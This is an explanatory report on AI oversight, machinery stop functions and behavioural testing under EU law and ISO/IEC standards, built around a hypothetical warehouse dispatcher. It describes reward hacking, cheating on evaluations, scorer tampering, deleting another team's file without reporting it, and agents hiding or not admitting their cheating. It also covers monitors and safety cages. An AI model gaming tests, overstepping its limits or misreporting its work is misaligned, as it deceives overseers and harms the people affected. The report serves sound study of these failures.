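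Alerts can also arrive in bursts. Two hundred alerts in 16 hours average about one every five minutes, which is manageable, but when a fallen pallet blocks an aisle, 20 may arrive in a minute. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, the last waits nearly ten minutes, while Truck 17 needs an answer within 15 seconds. EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. A route through the walkway leaves too little time to work through a queue of alerts, so the route needs a built-in limit, and the supervisor's time is better spent on slower problems.

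### Automation bias and the value of an override

The table shows how many bad decisions reach a supervisor, who may still approve them. The law firm DLA Piper warns that in high-volume work, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them without anyone noticing. Someone who has seen 184 false alarms among 200 alerts has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

The benefit of an override depends on how often the supervisor cancels bad assignments and how often they cancel good ones. In the next table, each supervisor sees the same 200 alerts, and cancelling a good assignment does a tenth of the harm of letting a bad one through. Net benefit is measured in bad assignments avoided.

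| Supervisor | Cancels bad / good assignments | Bad ones stopped | Good ones cancelled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 75% / 5% | 12 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| Trusting | 25% / 5% | 4 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Guessing | 25% / 25% | 4 | 46 | −0.6 |

All three supervisors have the same right to override and the same button. The attentive supervisor uses it to prevent most of the harm that the alerts reveal, while the warehouse would do slightly better if the guessing supervisor didn't have it. A manager can't tell from the number of overrides which kind of supervisor is on shift. The trusting supervisor cancels about 13 assignments a day, 4 of them bad, and an excellent supervisor who cancelled 12 bad assignments and one good one would have the same total.

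Measuring the rates requires cases where the right answer is known. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system is made to produce wrong outputs to test the judgement of the people using it. The software company could mix 20 unsafe routes into a training session on a simulator, so that no truck follows them. If a supervisor rejects 15, the rejection rate is 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. With 75 rejections out of 100 unsafe routes, it narrows to between 66% and 82%. A session with many planted errors also makes people more suspicious than they are in normal work, so the measured rate is probably too high.

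A forced error test measures supervisors' mistakes but doesn't show whether automation bias caused them. A supervisor may approve an unsafe route because the dispatcher proposed it, or because the supervisor doesn't know that pickers use the walkway. A controlled comparison can separate these causes by randomly assigning supervisors either to see each case with the dispatcher's proposal or to plan the same cases unaided. If the unaided group chooses the unsafe route in 10% of cases and the other group accepts it in 50%, the proposal accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points. If both groups choose it in half the cases, the supervisors need a better map, and a warning about automation bias would not help.

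*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts empirical tests with checklists. A checklist is simple to apply but may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. It is also hard to finish, because it could always include another requirement on the overseer's skills or shift length, and it is unclear how often an assessor should repeat it. These criticisms are fair, but the last also applies to empirical tests, since monthly retraining can change the kinds of errors the dispatcher makes, and a supervisor who passed an earlier test may miss the new errors.

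Clause 5.5.2 of prEN 18229-3, "Testing for automation bias", appears to favour an empirical approach. If it contains a requirement, it goes well beyond Article 14, under which people need only be able to remain aware of the bias. However, the contents list shows the clauses on awareness and testing both starting on page 21, as does the next topic, so together they fill less than a page. That is enough room to require a provider to run a test, but hardly enough to specify a comparison group, a number of cases and a pass mark.

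The draft is aimed primarily at providers, and a provider will probably test its interface on rested volunteers. But the bias that matters is that of a supervisor in the seventh hour of a shift, with a ringing phone and pressure from a manager to avoid delays. The EDPS report, in the copy published by Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2025), lists fair working conditions and sufficient time for review among the measures that make oversight effective. Only the warehouse operator can provide these. The provider's test could at least establish how many alerts an hour a supervisor can handle before accuracy falls, and the instructions for use could state that number as a limit.

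A right to override is more useful than these calculations imply, because they assume that the supervisor checks the dispatcher's work with the same information. People are much more useful when they know something that the system does not. A supervisor who has just heard that the floor in aisle 12 is wet, or that a picker has hurt her back, can improve on a plan that was correct according to the data. Such interventions happen only a few times a day and don't require reviewing 20,000 decisions, but they depend entirely on a working cancel command. They are the best reason to make override a firm requirement even where routine review achieves little.

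Overrides are also evidence about the system. DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing them so that patterns of disagreement lead to changes in training and in the model. If supervisors cancel a dozen routes through the walkway in one week, the developers have good reason to review a reward that depends on distance but not on pedestrians. If they retrain the model without reviewing the reward, supervisors will have to keep cancelling the same routes.

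## Stop functions and safe states in machinery standards

The shift supervisor can cancel a route only if the software company has built a command for it. A picker who wants to stop a truck has more legal protection, because European law has for decades required manufacturers to build machines that people can stop. This requirement applies to the machine itself, so an inspector can check it by pressing its stop button.

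Firm rules suit moving machinery because it can crush a hand in less than a second, and the remedy is nearly always to brake or cut the power. A bad decision about who does which job has no standard remedy, because somebody has to work out a better assignment. A stop function also does not change the dispatcher's rule for choosing routes.

### Who or what can stop a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 8, 20 and 47 of the Regulation in July but did not change that date.

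Annex III of the Regulation, in the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The exceptions are hand-held or hand-guided machines and those where an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. People must be able to see and reach the control quickly, and it must work in every operating mode. The stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, which must permit a restart without triggering it. The device must also be a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it instead of guarding a blade.

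ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), or ISO 13850, sets design requirements for emergency stops, whatever energy the machine runs on. A single human action must trigger the stop, which then takes priority over everything else the machine is doing. The stop may cut the power immediately or only after controlled braking. A truck with a heavy pallet on raised forks may need controlled braking, because an abrupt halt could throw the load. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015), the British edition, has an annex that links the standard to the Directive's legal requirements.

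ISO 10218 applies the same idea to industrial robots. In the 2025 editions, part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the finished application, including the cell around it. A robot needs an emergency stop that people can press and a protective stop that a device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. The new editions also include an earlier specification on robots that share a workspace with people. Such a robot can, for example, keep a distance from people that depends on its speed, or limit the force of any contact. After a stop and a reset, a robot resumes the same program.

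For driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for brakes, emergency stops and devices that detect people in the truck's path. Its tests use cylinders to represent a person's leg and a person lying on the floor. The standard matters more because the Regulation's emergency stop clause, read literally, covers a truck's forks but not its driving. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III, on mobile machinery, excludes the "travelling function" from the whole section on stopping.

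To protect people from the moving truck, the Regulation instead requires self-propelled machinery to be able to slow down, stop and brake safely. Autonomous machinery must also work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The requirement for a red stop button that a picker can press on a passing truck therefore comes mainly from ISO 3691-4, which is voluntary. A manufacturer that left the button out would still have to show that its truck was safe without it.

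The Directive assumed that a machine had a driver or operator. The Regulation adds, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor autonomous mobile machinery remotely. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. The only commands the supervisor may give are to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are operational.

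The supervisory function must therefore not let the shift supervisor give truck 17's pallet to truck 23. This restriction is sensible, since somebody directing a truck from an office could hit a person outside the camera's view. But a supervisor with every legally required power over the trucks may be unable to change their assignments, because that takes a separate command in the dispatcher.

### How reliable a stop function must be

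Functional safety concerns whether safeguards such as stop buttons work when needed, and its general standard is IEC 61508. ISO 13849-1 applies similar methods to machine controls and grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop, and ISO 3691-4 requires level d for the detection of people.

Level d allows an average of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508 for functions in frequent use. A failure is dangerous if the truck can no longer stop for a person. The warehouse runs 60 trucks for 4,000 hours each a year, or 240,000 truck-hours. At the upper limit, the fleet would have 240,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.24 dangerous failures a year, or about one every four years, compared with about one every 42 years at the lower limit. A failure can injure someone only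 if a person is in the truck's way before anyone notices the fault.

No AI standard among the three families sets a comparable figure for a supervisor's cancel command. The machinery figure, however, covers only random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. A programming error is a "systematic failure", which occurs whenever its cause is present and disappears only when somebody changes the design or the way of working. Machinery standards address these failures largely through process requirements for how engineers specify, write and check software. A reward that ignores pedestrians resembles a systematic failure, since it affects all 60 trucks at once and a second scanner on each would not correct it.

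### Control systems that change their own behaviour

Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III contains special requirements for the control systems of machines that can act with some autonomy and whose "behaviour or logic" is wholly or partly "self-evolving":

- They must not make the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, with each item kept for one year.
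- It must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" so that it remains inherently safe.

The limit on task and movement space is the closest these documents come to a system requirement on what a model may do. An assessor can test it by ordering a truck into a forbidden aisle and checking whether the truck enters. The limit also applies regardless of what the model has learned, so people can enforce it without understanding the model.

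But the manufacturer defines the space, and the model may pursue any objective within it. A truck must stay out of the walkway if the manufacturer excludes it, however much distance the shortcut would save. But if the manufacturer includes the walkway because trucks sometimes have to cross it, the clause doesn't stop them from using it as a shortcut. The clause also doesn't prevent late orders, because a truck can neglect a distant aisle without leaving its permitted space.

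The data covered by the recording duty would help explain why a truck's safety system failed to brake, but probably not why the dispatcher chose the route. They serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the clause gives an injured picker no access to them.

The duty to keep the machine correctable could be the most far-reaching, depending on what "correct" means. Cancelling a movement, changing a setting and replacing a model would all be corrections, but only the last two change future decisions. The Regulation does not specify who must be able to make corrections or how quickly. A manager could not use the clause to make the dispatcher more punctual, because its aim is to maintain inherent safety.

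Another rule in the same section applies to every control system and limits learning more directly. The manufacturer must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, whether the machine or an operator makes them, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A truck that learned to follow pickers more closely to save time would breach this rule even if it never left its permitted space. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

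Manufacturers must meet all of these requirements, but where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet one in full, they must come as close as possible. This allowance could lead to disputes over learned control systems.

#### Does the Regulation reach the dispatcher?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. A narrow reading includes only machines that keep learning in use, while a wide one also includes a camera whose model the manufacturer trained once and then froze. The choice of reading affects cost as well as design, because a notified body must assess machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour.

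The dispatcher is an even harder case because it is another company's software and sends destinations to trucks that have their own controls. But the European Union's definition of machinery also includes assemblies of machines arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole" for the same end. Sixty trucks under one dispatcher arguably fit that description. If they do, the dispatcher is part of the assembly's control system, and whoever put the assembly together must assess the risks from interactions between the machines.

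The software company could answer that each truck carries its pallet safely without the others, so the fleet is 60 separate machines that receive orders. Both readings are plausible. A warehouse operator that buys the trucks and the dispatcher separately should settle in the contracts who is responsible for the combination, because otherwise the operator may itself become the manufacturer.

#### Standards for the new requirements

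Standards could settle some of these questions. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the first standards on self-evolving behaviour and on autonomous mobile machinery. The request also covers revisions of the existing standards on robots and driverless trucks.

Under the request, a harmonised machinery standard must not make conformity depend on organisational requirements such as a management system, or refer to a management system standard as a requirement. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, consists largely of such requirements. A truck manufacturer therefore can't rely on good management to conform to a machinery standard if its truck doesn't stop as required, although it may need good management to build a truck that does.

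### AI inside or beside a safety function

Functional safety engineers traditionally specify what a safety function must do, then check the product against that specification. With machine learning, much of a product's behaviour comes from data rather than a specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It proposes classifying AI by how closely it is connected with the safety function. The warehouse examples in the table are invented.

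| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A camera that recognises people and stops the truck |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | Software that looks for faults in the scanner |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the braking logic |
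| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A dispatcher that changes how often trucks meet people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Software that reads pallet labels |

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough, so the technical report gives no way to use it at levels A to C. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III. At levels A to C, the scheme also assumes that a model learns only during development. Learning during a shift would not meet this condition, but monthly retraining might if the software company verified every new model as a new product.

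The software company would probably place its dispatcher at level D, because the trucks' scanners work without it. But ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and a dispatcher that finds a shortcut through the walkway raises the demand on those scanners.

Suppose the shortcut raises the number of meetings between trucks and pickers from 10 to 200 an hour, as in the earlier example, and a scanner failure goes unnoticed for an hour. If the meetings are spread evenly over the fleet and occur at random, each truck has an average of 0.17 meetings an hour on the old routes and 3.3 on the new ones. The chance that the faulty truck meets at least one picker in that hour rises from 15% to 96%. With 0.24 failures a year, a truck that cannot detect people would meet a picker about once every 27 years on the old routes and once every four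 years on the new ones, even though the scanners would still meet performance level d.

#### A conventional safeguard around the model

ISO/IEC prefers a robust architecture to improving the AI alone. One option is a monitor that switches to a simpler back-up function, or cuts the power, when the AI's output looks unsafe. The monitor can itself use AI, but the designers then have to justify its independence from the system it monitors. The model's own confidence is a poor indicator of unsafe output, because classifiers' wrong answers often come with high confidence.

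Another option is a "safety cage", in which a conventional function restricts the AI to a safe range of actions. In the warehouse, an ordinary program in each truck could block any route through the walkway. This would also be a natural way to meet the Regulation's limit on movement space. The dispatcher could still optimise everything else, and monthly retraining would not change that restriction.

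A cage has to allow for stopping distance. Truck 17 travels at 2 metres per second and needs up to 2 seconds to receive a command and stop, so it may cover 4 metres. The limit therefore has to act more than 4 metres before the edge of the walkway, to leave a margin for a wet floor. But if the cage is so tight that the AI just reproduces the limits, there is no reason to use the AI.

The technical report contains no requirements, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. Both documents cover the same three uses: AI within a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. DIN describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and still listed it as a project in May 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft,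 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

Part 1 could be the most useful of the three for a buyer, since it could turn the conventional safeguard from good advice into something a contract can require. It would still address only hazards that engineers have identified. IEC 61508 defines a safety function by its ability to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A collision is clearly such an event, but a working day paced slightly too fast is much harder to describe as one.

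### A stopped truck and an unsafe pace

Under policy B, the dispatcher assigns 1,100 lines an hour to 40 pickers, or 27.5 lines each. Suppose an occupational physician finds that pickers handling these goods start to injure their backs above 25 lines an hour. A picker sees truck 17 coming too close and presses its emergency stop. The truck stops and doesn't move again until somebody resets it. All the machinery requirements have worked as intended, but the dispatcher still assigns each picker 27.5 lines an hour.

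The stop may even increase the pace. If truck 17 blocks the picker's aisle for 10 minutes and the dispatcher keeps 27.5 lines in that hour's plan, the picker has to complete them in 50 minutes, a rate of 33 an hour. Pickers who notice this will hesitate before pressing the button again.

Stopping the other trucks, or the dispatcher itself, would end the strain but also stop the work, so no manager will do it every time the pace is 10% too high. A standstill is an obvious safe state for a collision hazard, but the safe state for overwork is a slower pace, which no stop function can select. The safe state transition in the draft prEN 18229-3 would help only if its "safe state" could include a reduced pace as well as a halt.

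The Regulation contains one principle about pace. To reduce fatigue and stress, section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to take account of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". That describes the problem well, but the section protects "operators", whom the European Union defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move machinery. A picker who takes shampoo off a pallet is arguably none of these. The principle also sets no maximum rate, and because it applies to the design of machinery, it covers the dispatcher only if the fleet counts as one assembly.

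The software company could add a conventional safeguard: a fixed rule that no picker receives more than 25 lines in any hour, including hours with a stoppage. With 40 pickers, the warehouse could then pick at most 1,000 lines an hour, the same as under policy A. An assessor could test this cap as easily as a stop button, but no machinery standard requires such a cap. The model would still be rewarded for more lines with less driving, and the cap would not limit weight, so after the next retraining somebody would have to check whether the fastest pickers were getting all the heavy boxes.

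## Testing what a system does

Finding out who gets the heavy boxes after a retraining requires testing how the dispatcher behaves. A software company can test extensively without ever doing this, because engineers use different kinds of test to answer different questions.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation also checks whether that specification is adequate for the intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of the European quality management standard, gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for measuring it in human blood serum. Validation in this sense is unrelated to the "validation dataset" that developers use to compare versions of a model during training.

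Accuracy testing compares outputs with known correct answers, usually on a fixed dataset. Robustness testing alters the input, for example with noise or missing data, and checks whether the output stays acceptable. Only behavioural testing deliberately includes situations where a shortcut would raise the system's score.

### Three passes and a failure

Suppose the software company has added a penalty for late orders to the reward, but still has none for meeting pedestrians. It tests the new dispatcher before selling it and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

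| Test | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Runs 5,000 simulated tasks against the specification, which allows four trucks in an aisle and 30 seconds for a new plan | Pass: both limits hold |
| Validation | Runs a two-week trial in the warehouse, while builders have the walkway closed for repairs | Pass: fast picking, few late orders, no near misses |
| Accuracy and robustness | Compares predicted completion times with 10,000 past tasks, then adds errors of up to a metre to the trucks' positions | Pass: 96% of predictions are within two minutes, and 98% of assignments stay acceptable |
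| Behavioural testing | Opens the walkway in a simulator and makes it a shortcut | Fail: trucks drive through it |

The company did nothing careless in the first three tests. Its specification had no rule about the walkway, the trial took place when nobody could use the walkway, and the historical tasks dated from when people still planned the routes.

In the behavioural test, the company varies how much distance the walkway saves and how many pickers are on it. The next table shows how often the dispatcher sends a truck through the walkway when the truck could go round instead.

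| Distance saved | Walkway empty | 30 pickers in the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 2% | 2% |
| 20 metres | 41% | 40% |
| 60 metres | 93% | 94% |

The share rises steeply with the distance saved and hardly changes with the number of people, so the model has learned to save distance but not to avoid pedestrians. The warehouse operator could find this out from the test without seeing the reward formula.

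Once the company knows about the shortcut, it can write a requirement that no route may cross an occupied walkway, and ordinary verification will check that requirement from then on. Much of the value of behavioural testing comes from finding requirements that nobody had thought to write.

Real systems show a similar gap between scores and behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, which is all an ordinary accuracy score would have shown. But 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so the models properly solved only 26.1% of the tasks.

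### Who picks the test and the pass mark

**Article 9 of the AI Act** requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, to find suitable measures against risks and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so the provider can't look at the results first and then set a pass mark just below them. The provider picks both the metric and the threshold, so the software company could choose collisions per thousand journeys, for instance, and never count how often trucks encounter people.

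**AI Act, Article 15.** High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider again chooses the metrics and levels, but it must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so buyers can at least compare vendors. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For systems that keep learning after sale, the article also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The cybersecurity rules cover inputs that an attacker designs to mislead a model. The shortcut fits none of these descriptions well, because it involves no incorrect data, malfunction or attack. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article does not require providers to use any particular one.

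**Clause 8.4 of draft EN 18286** has the most detailed testing duties of the group. The provider must document test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and the foreseeable misuse the provider has identified. These must follow best practice, include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results, and set out the test conditions so that the tests are reproducible. The provider chooses the tests and measures, but an assessor could reject a plan that has no such measures or that another team could not repeat.

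The shortcut is not misuse, so an assessor who wanted a test for it would have to argue that a test plan without pedestrians does not suit the intended purpose. That argument is fair if the instructions describe a floor shared by trucks and people.

The validation rules are more useful for a dispatcher that is retrained monthly. Under the October 2025 text, the provider must complete validation before release even for modifications that are not substantial, so each month's model would need its own validation. The provider must also use the results to evaluate risks, but the rules do not repeat the references to misuse and reproducible conditions. An example in the clause describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate when a system manages workers, but the recommendation it illustrates is only to consider consultation. A provider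 can therefore conform without asking the people most likely to know about the walkway.

For accuracy testing, CEN-CENELEC refers readers to another draft, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed that number as a transparency standard, and its list of major European projects included no general standard on accuracy or robustness. The performance standards on its European and international lists cover computer vision, language processing and tasks such as classification and recommendation. None of them obviously suits software that plans the movements of 60 trucks, so the software company would probably have to devise its own measures.

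**Clause 8 of draft prEN 18228**, the risk management standard, has about three pages on testing. The contents list in the May 2026 sample from iTeh Standards shows headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting. The sample defines testing to include activities that help with the "discovery and evaluation of properties", which is broad enough to cover an experiment with the walkway. The provider presumably chooses the tests, and the test plan belongs in the risk management file. If nobody has listed the shortcut as a hazard, nothing in the file would prompt a test for it.

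The draft defines real-world testing as testing a system in its intended surroundings rather than in a simulation. This is a good way to measure late orders, but a responsible company would not use it to find out whether trucks drive among 30 pickers unless it replaced the pickers with dummies.

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures, and to specify criteria for their use. The guidance suggests considering whether the test data represent the domain of use, and setting release criteria and acceptable error rates. The organisation decides whether to adopt the control and, if it does, chooses the tests and the pass mark.

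All these provisions are process requirements. For a system under Annex III, one company may write the specification, choose the tests, set the pass mark and declare that the system has passed.

### The ISO/IEC testing series

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI. Its first published technical specification, part 2, is an overview with requirements and guidance on applying the general software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Testers choose tests based on the risks. The contents list has headings for specialist tests of data quality and of AI models, and for measures of coverage, meaning how much of the system or its possible inputs the tests exercise.

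No heading mentions shortcut-taking, changed incentives or a system's response to being stopped. A test team could still test for all three through the risk-based method, but only if it thinks of the risks first. For example, if the team lists "the model may save distance at pedestrians' expense" as a risk, the method leads to an experiment like the one with the walkway.

Other parts come closer, but they are unfinished:

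- **Part 3** covers verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation, including how AI components interact with the rest of a system. ISO/IEC (2026) describes this draft as guidance. It could help the software company build a credible simulator.
- **Part 7** covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The scope from ISO/IEC offers guidance on risks, objectives and "attack vectors", a term that suggests an outside attacker more than a model exploiting its own reward. The project began in April 2025, and ISO/IEC still had it at an early stage in August 2026.
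- **Part 8** covers systems that turn text prompts into text. ISO/IEC plans requirements as well as guidance for it, with red teaming among the methods. The scope may be too narrow for an agent that issues production orders, because the text such an agent writes matters less than what it does in the ordering software.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys the available methods, and part 2 covers formal methods, which engineers can use to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a defined range. An engineer might prove, for example, that an error of up to a metre in truck 17's position never changes its route. For that one property, a proof is better evidence than any number of trials. But the proof would hold even if the route ran through the walkway, because it shows only that the error doesn't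 change the route, not that the route is safe.

A model's response to being stopped also needs its own test, because the control tests in ISO/IEC TS 8200 and tests for automation bias do not necessarily show whether the model's choices adapt to the supervisor's interventions. Suppose the dispatcher gets no reward for a cancelled task, so retraining favours routes that supervisors seldom cancel. Some of these routes will be better, but others may be bad routes assigned while supervisors were answering other alerts. The software company could run the same 300 situations in its simulator, once with an attentive supervisor and once with a busy one, and compare the routes. If the walkway appears in 2% of the first set and 20% of the second, the model has adapted to the gaps in supervision, which can happen without any intent.

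### How much 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the company tests 300 assignments and finds no unsafe ones. If each assignment is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such series of tests would find no unsafe assignments. For *n* tests with no failures, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

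| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 20,000 daily decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far below the bound, or zero, but 300 tests can't show that. A dispatcher that makes one bad decision in every 1,000, or 20 a day, has a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure.

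A simulator that runs ten tests a second can finish sixty thousand in less than two hours. A person who spent 30 seconds judging whether each assignment was acceptable would need 500 hours, so the company needs a program to do the judging, and that program can also make mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 assignments come from ten shifts, 30 from each, and all those in a shift succeed or fail together because they share a floor layout and staff. The company then has only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

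The tests must also resemble the work. If a blocked aisle affects one decision in 200, a random sample of 300 decisions contains one or two of these on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. If the company instead runs 300 tests with blocked aisles and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is about 1%. With 100 such decisions a day, this allows about one failure a day. For rare but dangerous situations, choosing the tests deliberately is therefore much more efficient than sampling ordinary work.

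Articles 9 and 15, clause 8.4 and the ISO/IEC control do not set a minimum number of tests or a confidence level. A vendor could therefore advertise "no unsafe routes in testing" after 300 trials and still meet the duty to have a documented limit. Buyers will learn more if they also ask for the upper bound on the rate of unsafe routes, which the vendor can calculate in a minute.

### Cheating rates in frontier agents

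Researchers have gone further with behavioural tests for general-purpose AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat when completing ordinary tasks. It has results for 20 models, each scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

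Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A test that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

The differences between models are large, but the individual figures are imprecise. Faisal reports that each variant ran five times and that Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The best score, 0.8%, may rest on very few incidents, because 25 scenarios with five repeats make 125 runs, and 0.8% of 125 is one run.

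The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating as capability increases, which suggests that buying a stronger model will not in itself solve the problem. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable, because models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, so testers have to examine their actions. AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

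Incentives and the behaviour of other agents also affect whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents from groups that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Testing one ordering agent therefore does not show a factory how ten will behave when they share a record.

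### From software agents to the warehouse

These results apply most directly to the language-model agent that issues production orders, since it may run on one of the same models. Suppose a planner tells the agent to reduce the number of overdue orders to zero, and it has permission to edit due dates. It can schedule the work or just move the dates. A tester could present this choice 300 times, with different customers and reasons for delay, and count how often the agent moves the dates. The tester would have to inspect the order records, because the overdue list would be empty in both cases.

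The percentages do not carry over to a factory, because test designers choose scenarios that contain a shortcut, while most factory orders contain none. If the agent handles 500 orders a day and 1% of them offer a usable shortcut, it has five opportunities a day to cheat. A cheating rate of 0.8% would then mean one incident every 25 days, and a rate of 62.8% about three a day. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from one incident every 17 days to one every two or three days. These estimates also assume that the agent behaves with production orders as it does with software tasks, which can only be established by testing.

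The dispatcher follows no written instructions, cannot search the internet and can only assign tasks, so it has far fewer ways to cheat. It can still exploit a gap in its reward. Testers can use the same design here: they create a situation in which the highest-scoring action is the wrong one, repeat it with small changes, and count how often the dispatcher takes that action. The dispatcher is easier to test in one respect, because its developers can list the terms of its reward and build a scenario around each.

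Written instructions only partly prevent agents from cheating. When Kouremetis added warnings against cheating, the strictest wording reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But warnings increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. A factory could reasonably include such a warning, but removing the agent's permission to edit due dates would be more reliable.

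### Should standards wait for better methods?

Many standards writers would reply that behavioural testing is too immature for a binding clause, and there is good evidence for this. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, a figure that Kouremetis considers far too low. The two studies cover different models and count different things, and NIST warns that its review tool may miss cases. Still, the wide gap between their findings suggests that the result depends heavily on how people look for cheating. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the state of the science and the independence of evaluators.

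A fixed test in a published standard would also lose its value quickly, because developers could train their models on it, either deliberately or because the text had ended up in their data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but anyone can buy a published standard and read the tests in it. Documents for particular sectors can be more specific, and Chinese bodies are trying this with benchmarks for robots and for industry models.

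These reasons justify keeping particular scenarios and pass marks out of a general standard, but not leaving out behavioural testing altogether. Clause 8.4 already requires providers to write plans, set limits and make tests repeatable, without naming any scenario. It could also require, in equally general terms, at least one test for each known way the system might score well and still defeat its purpose. It could require providers to report every failure rate with the number of runs and its upper bound, which can be calculated with statistical methods much older than machine learning.

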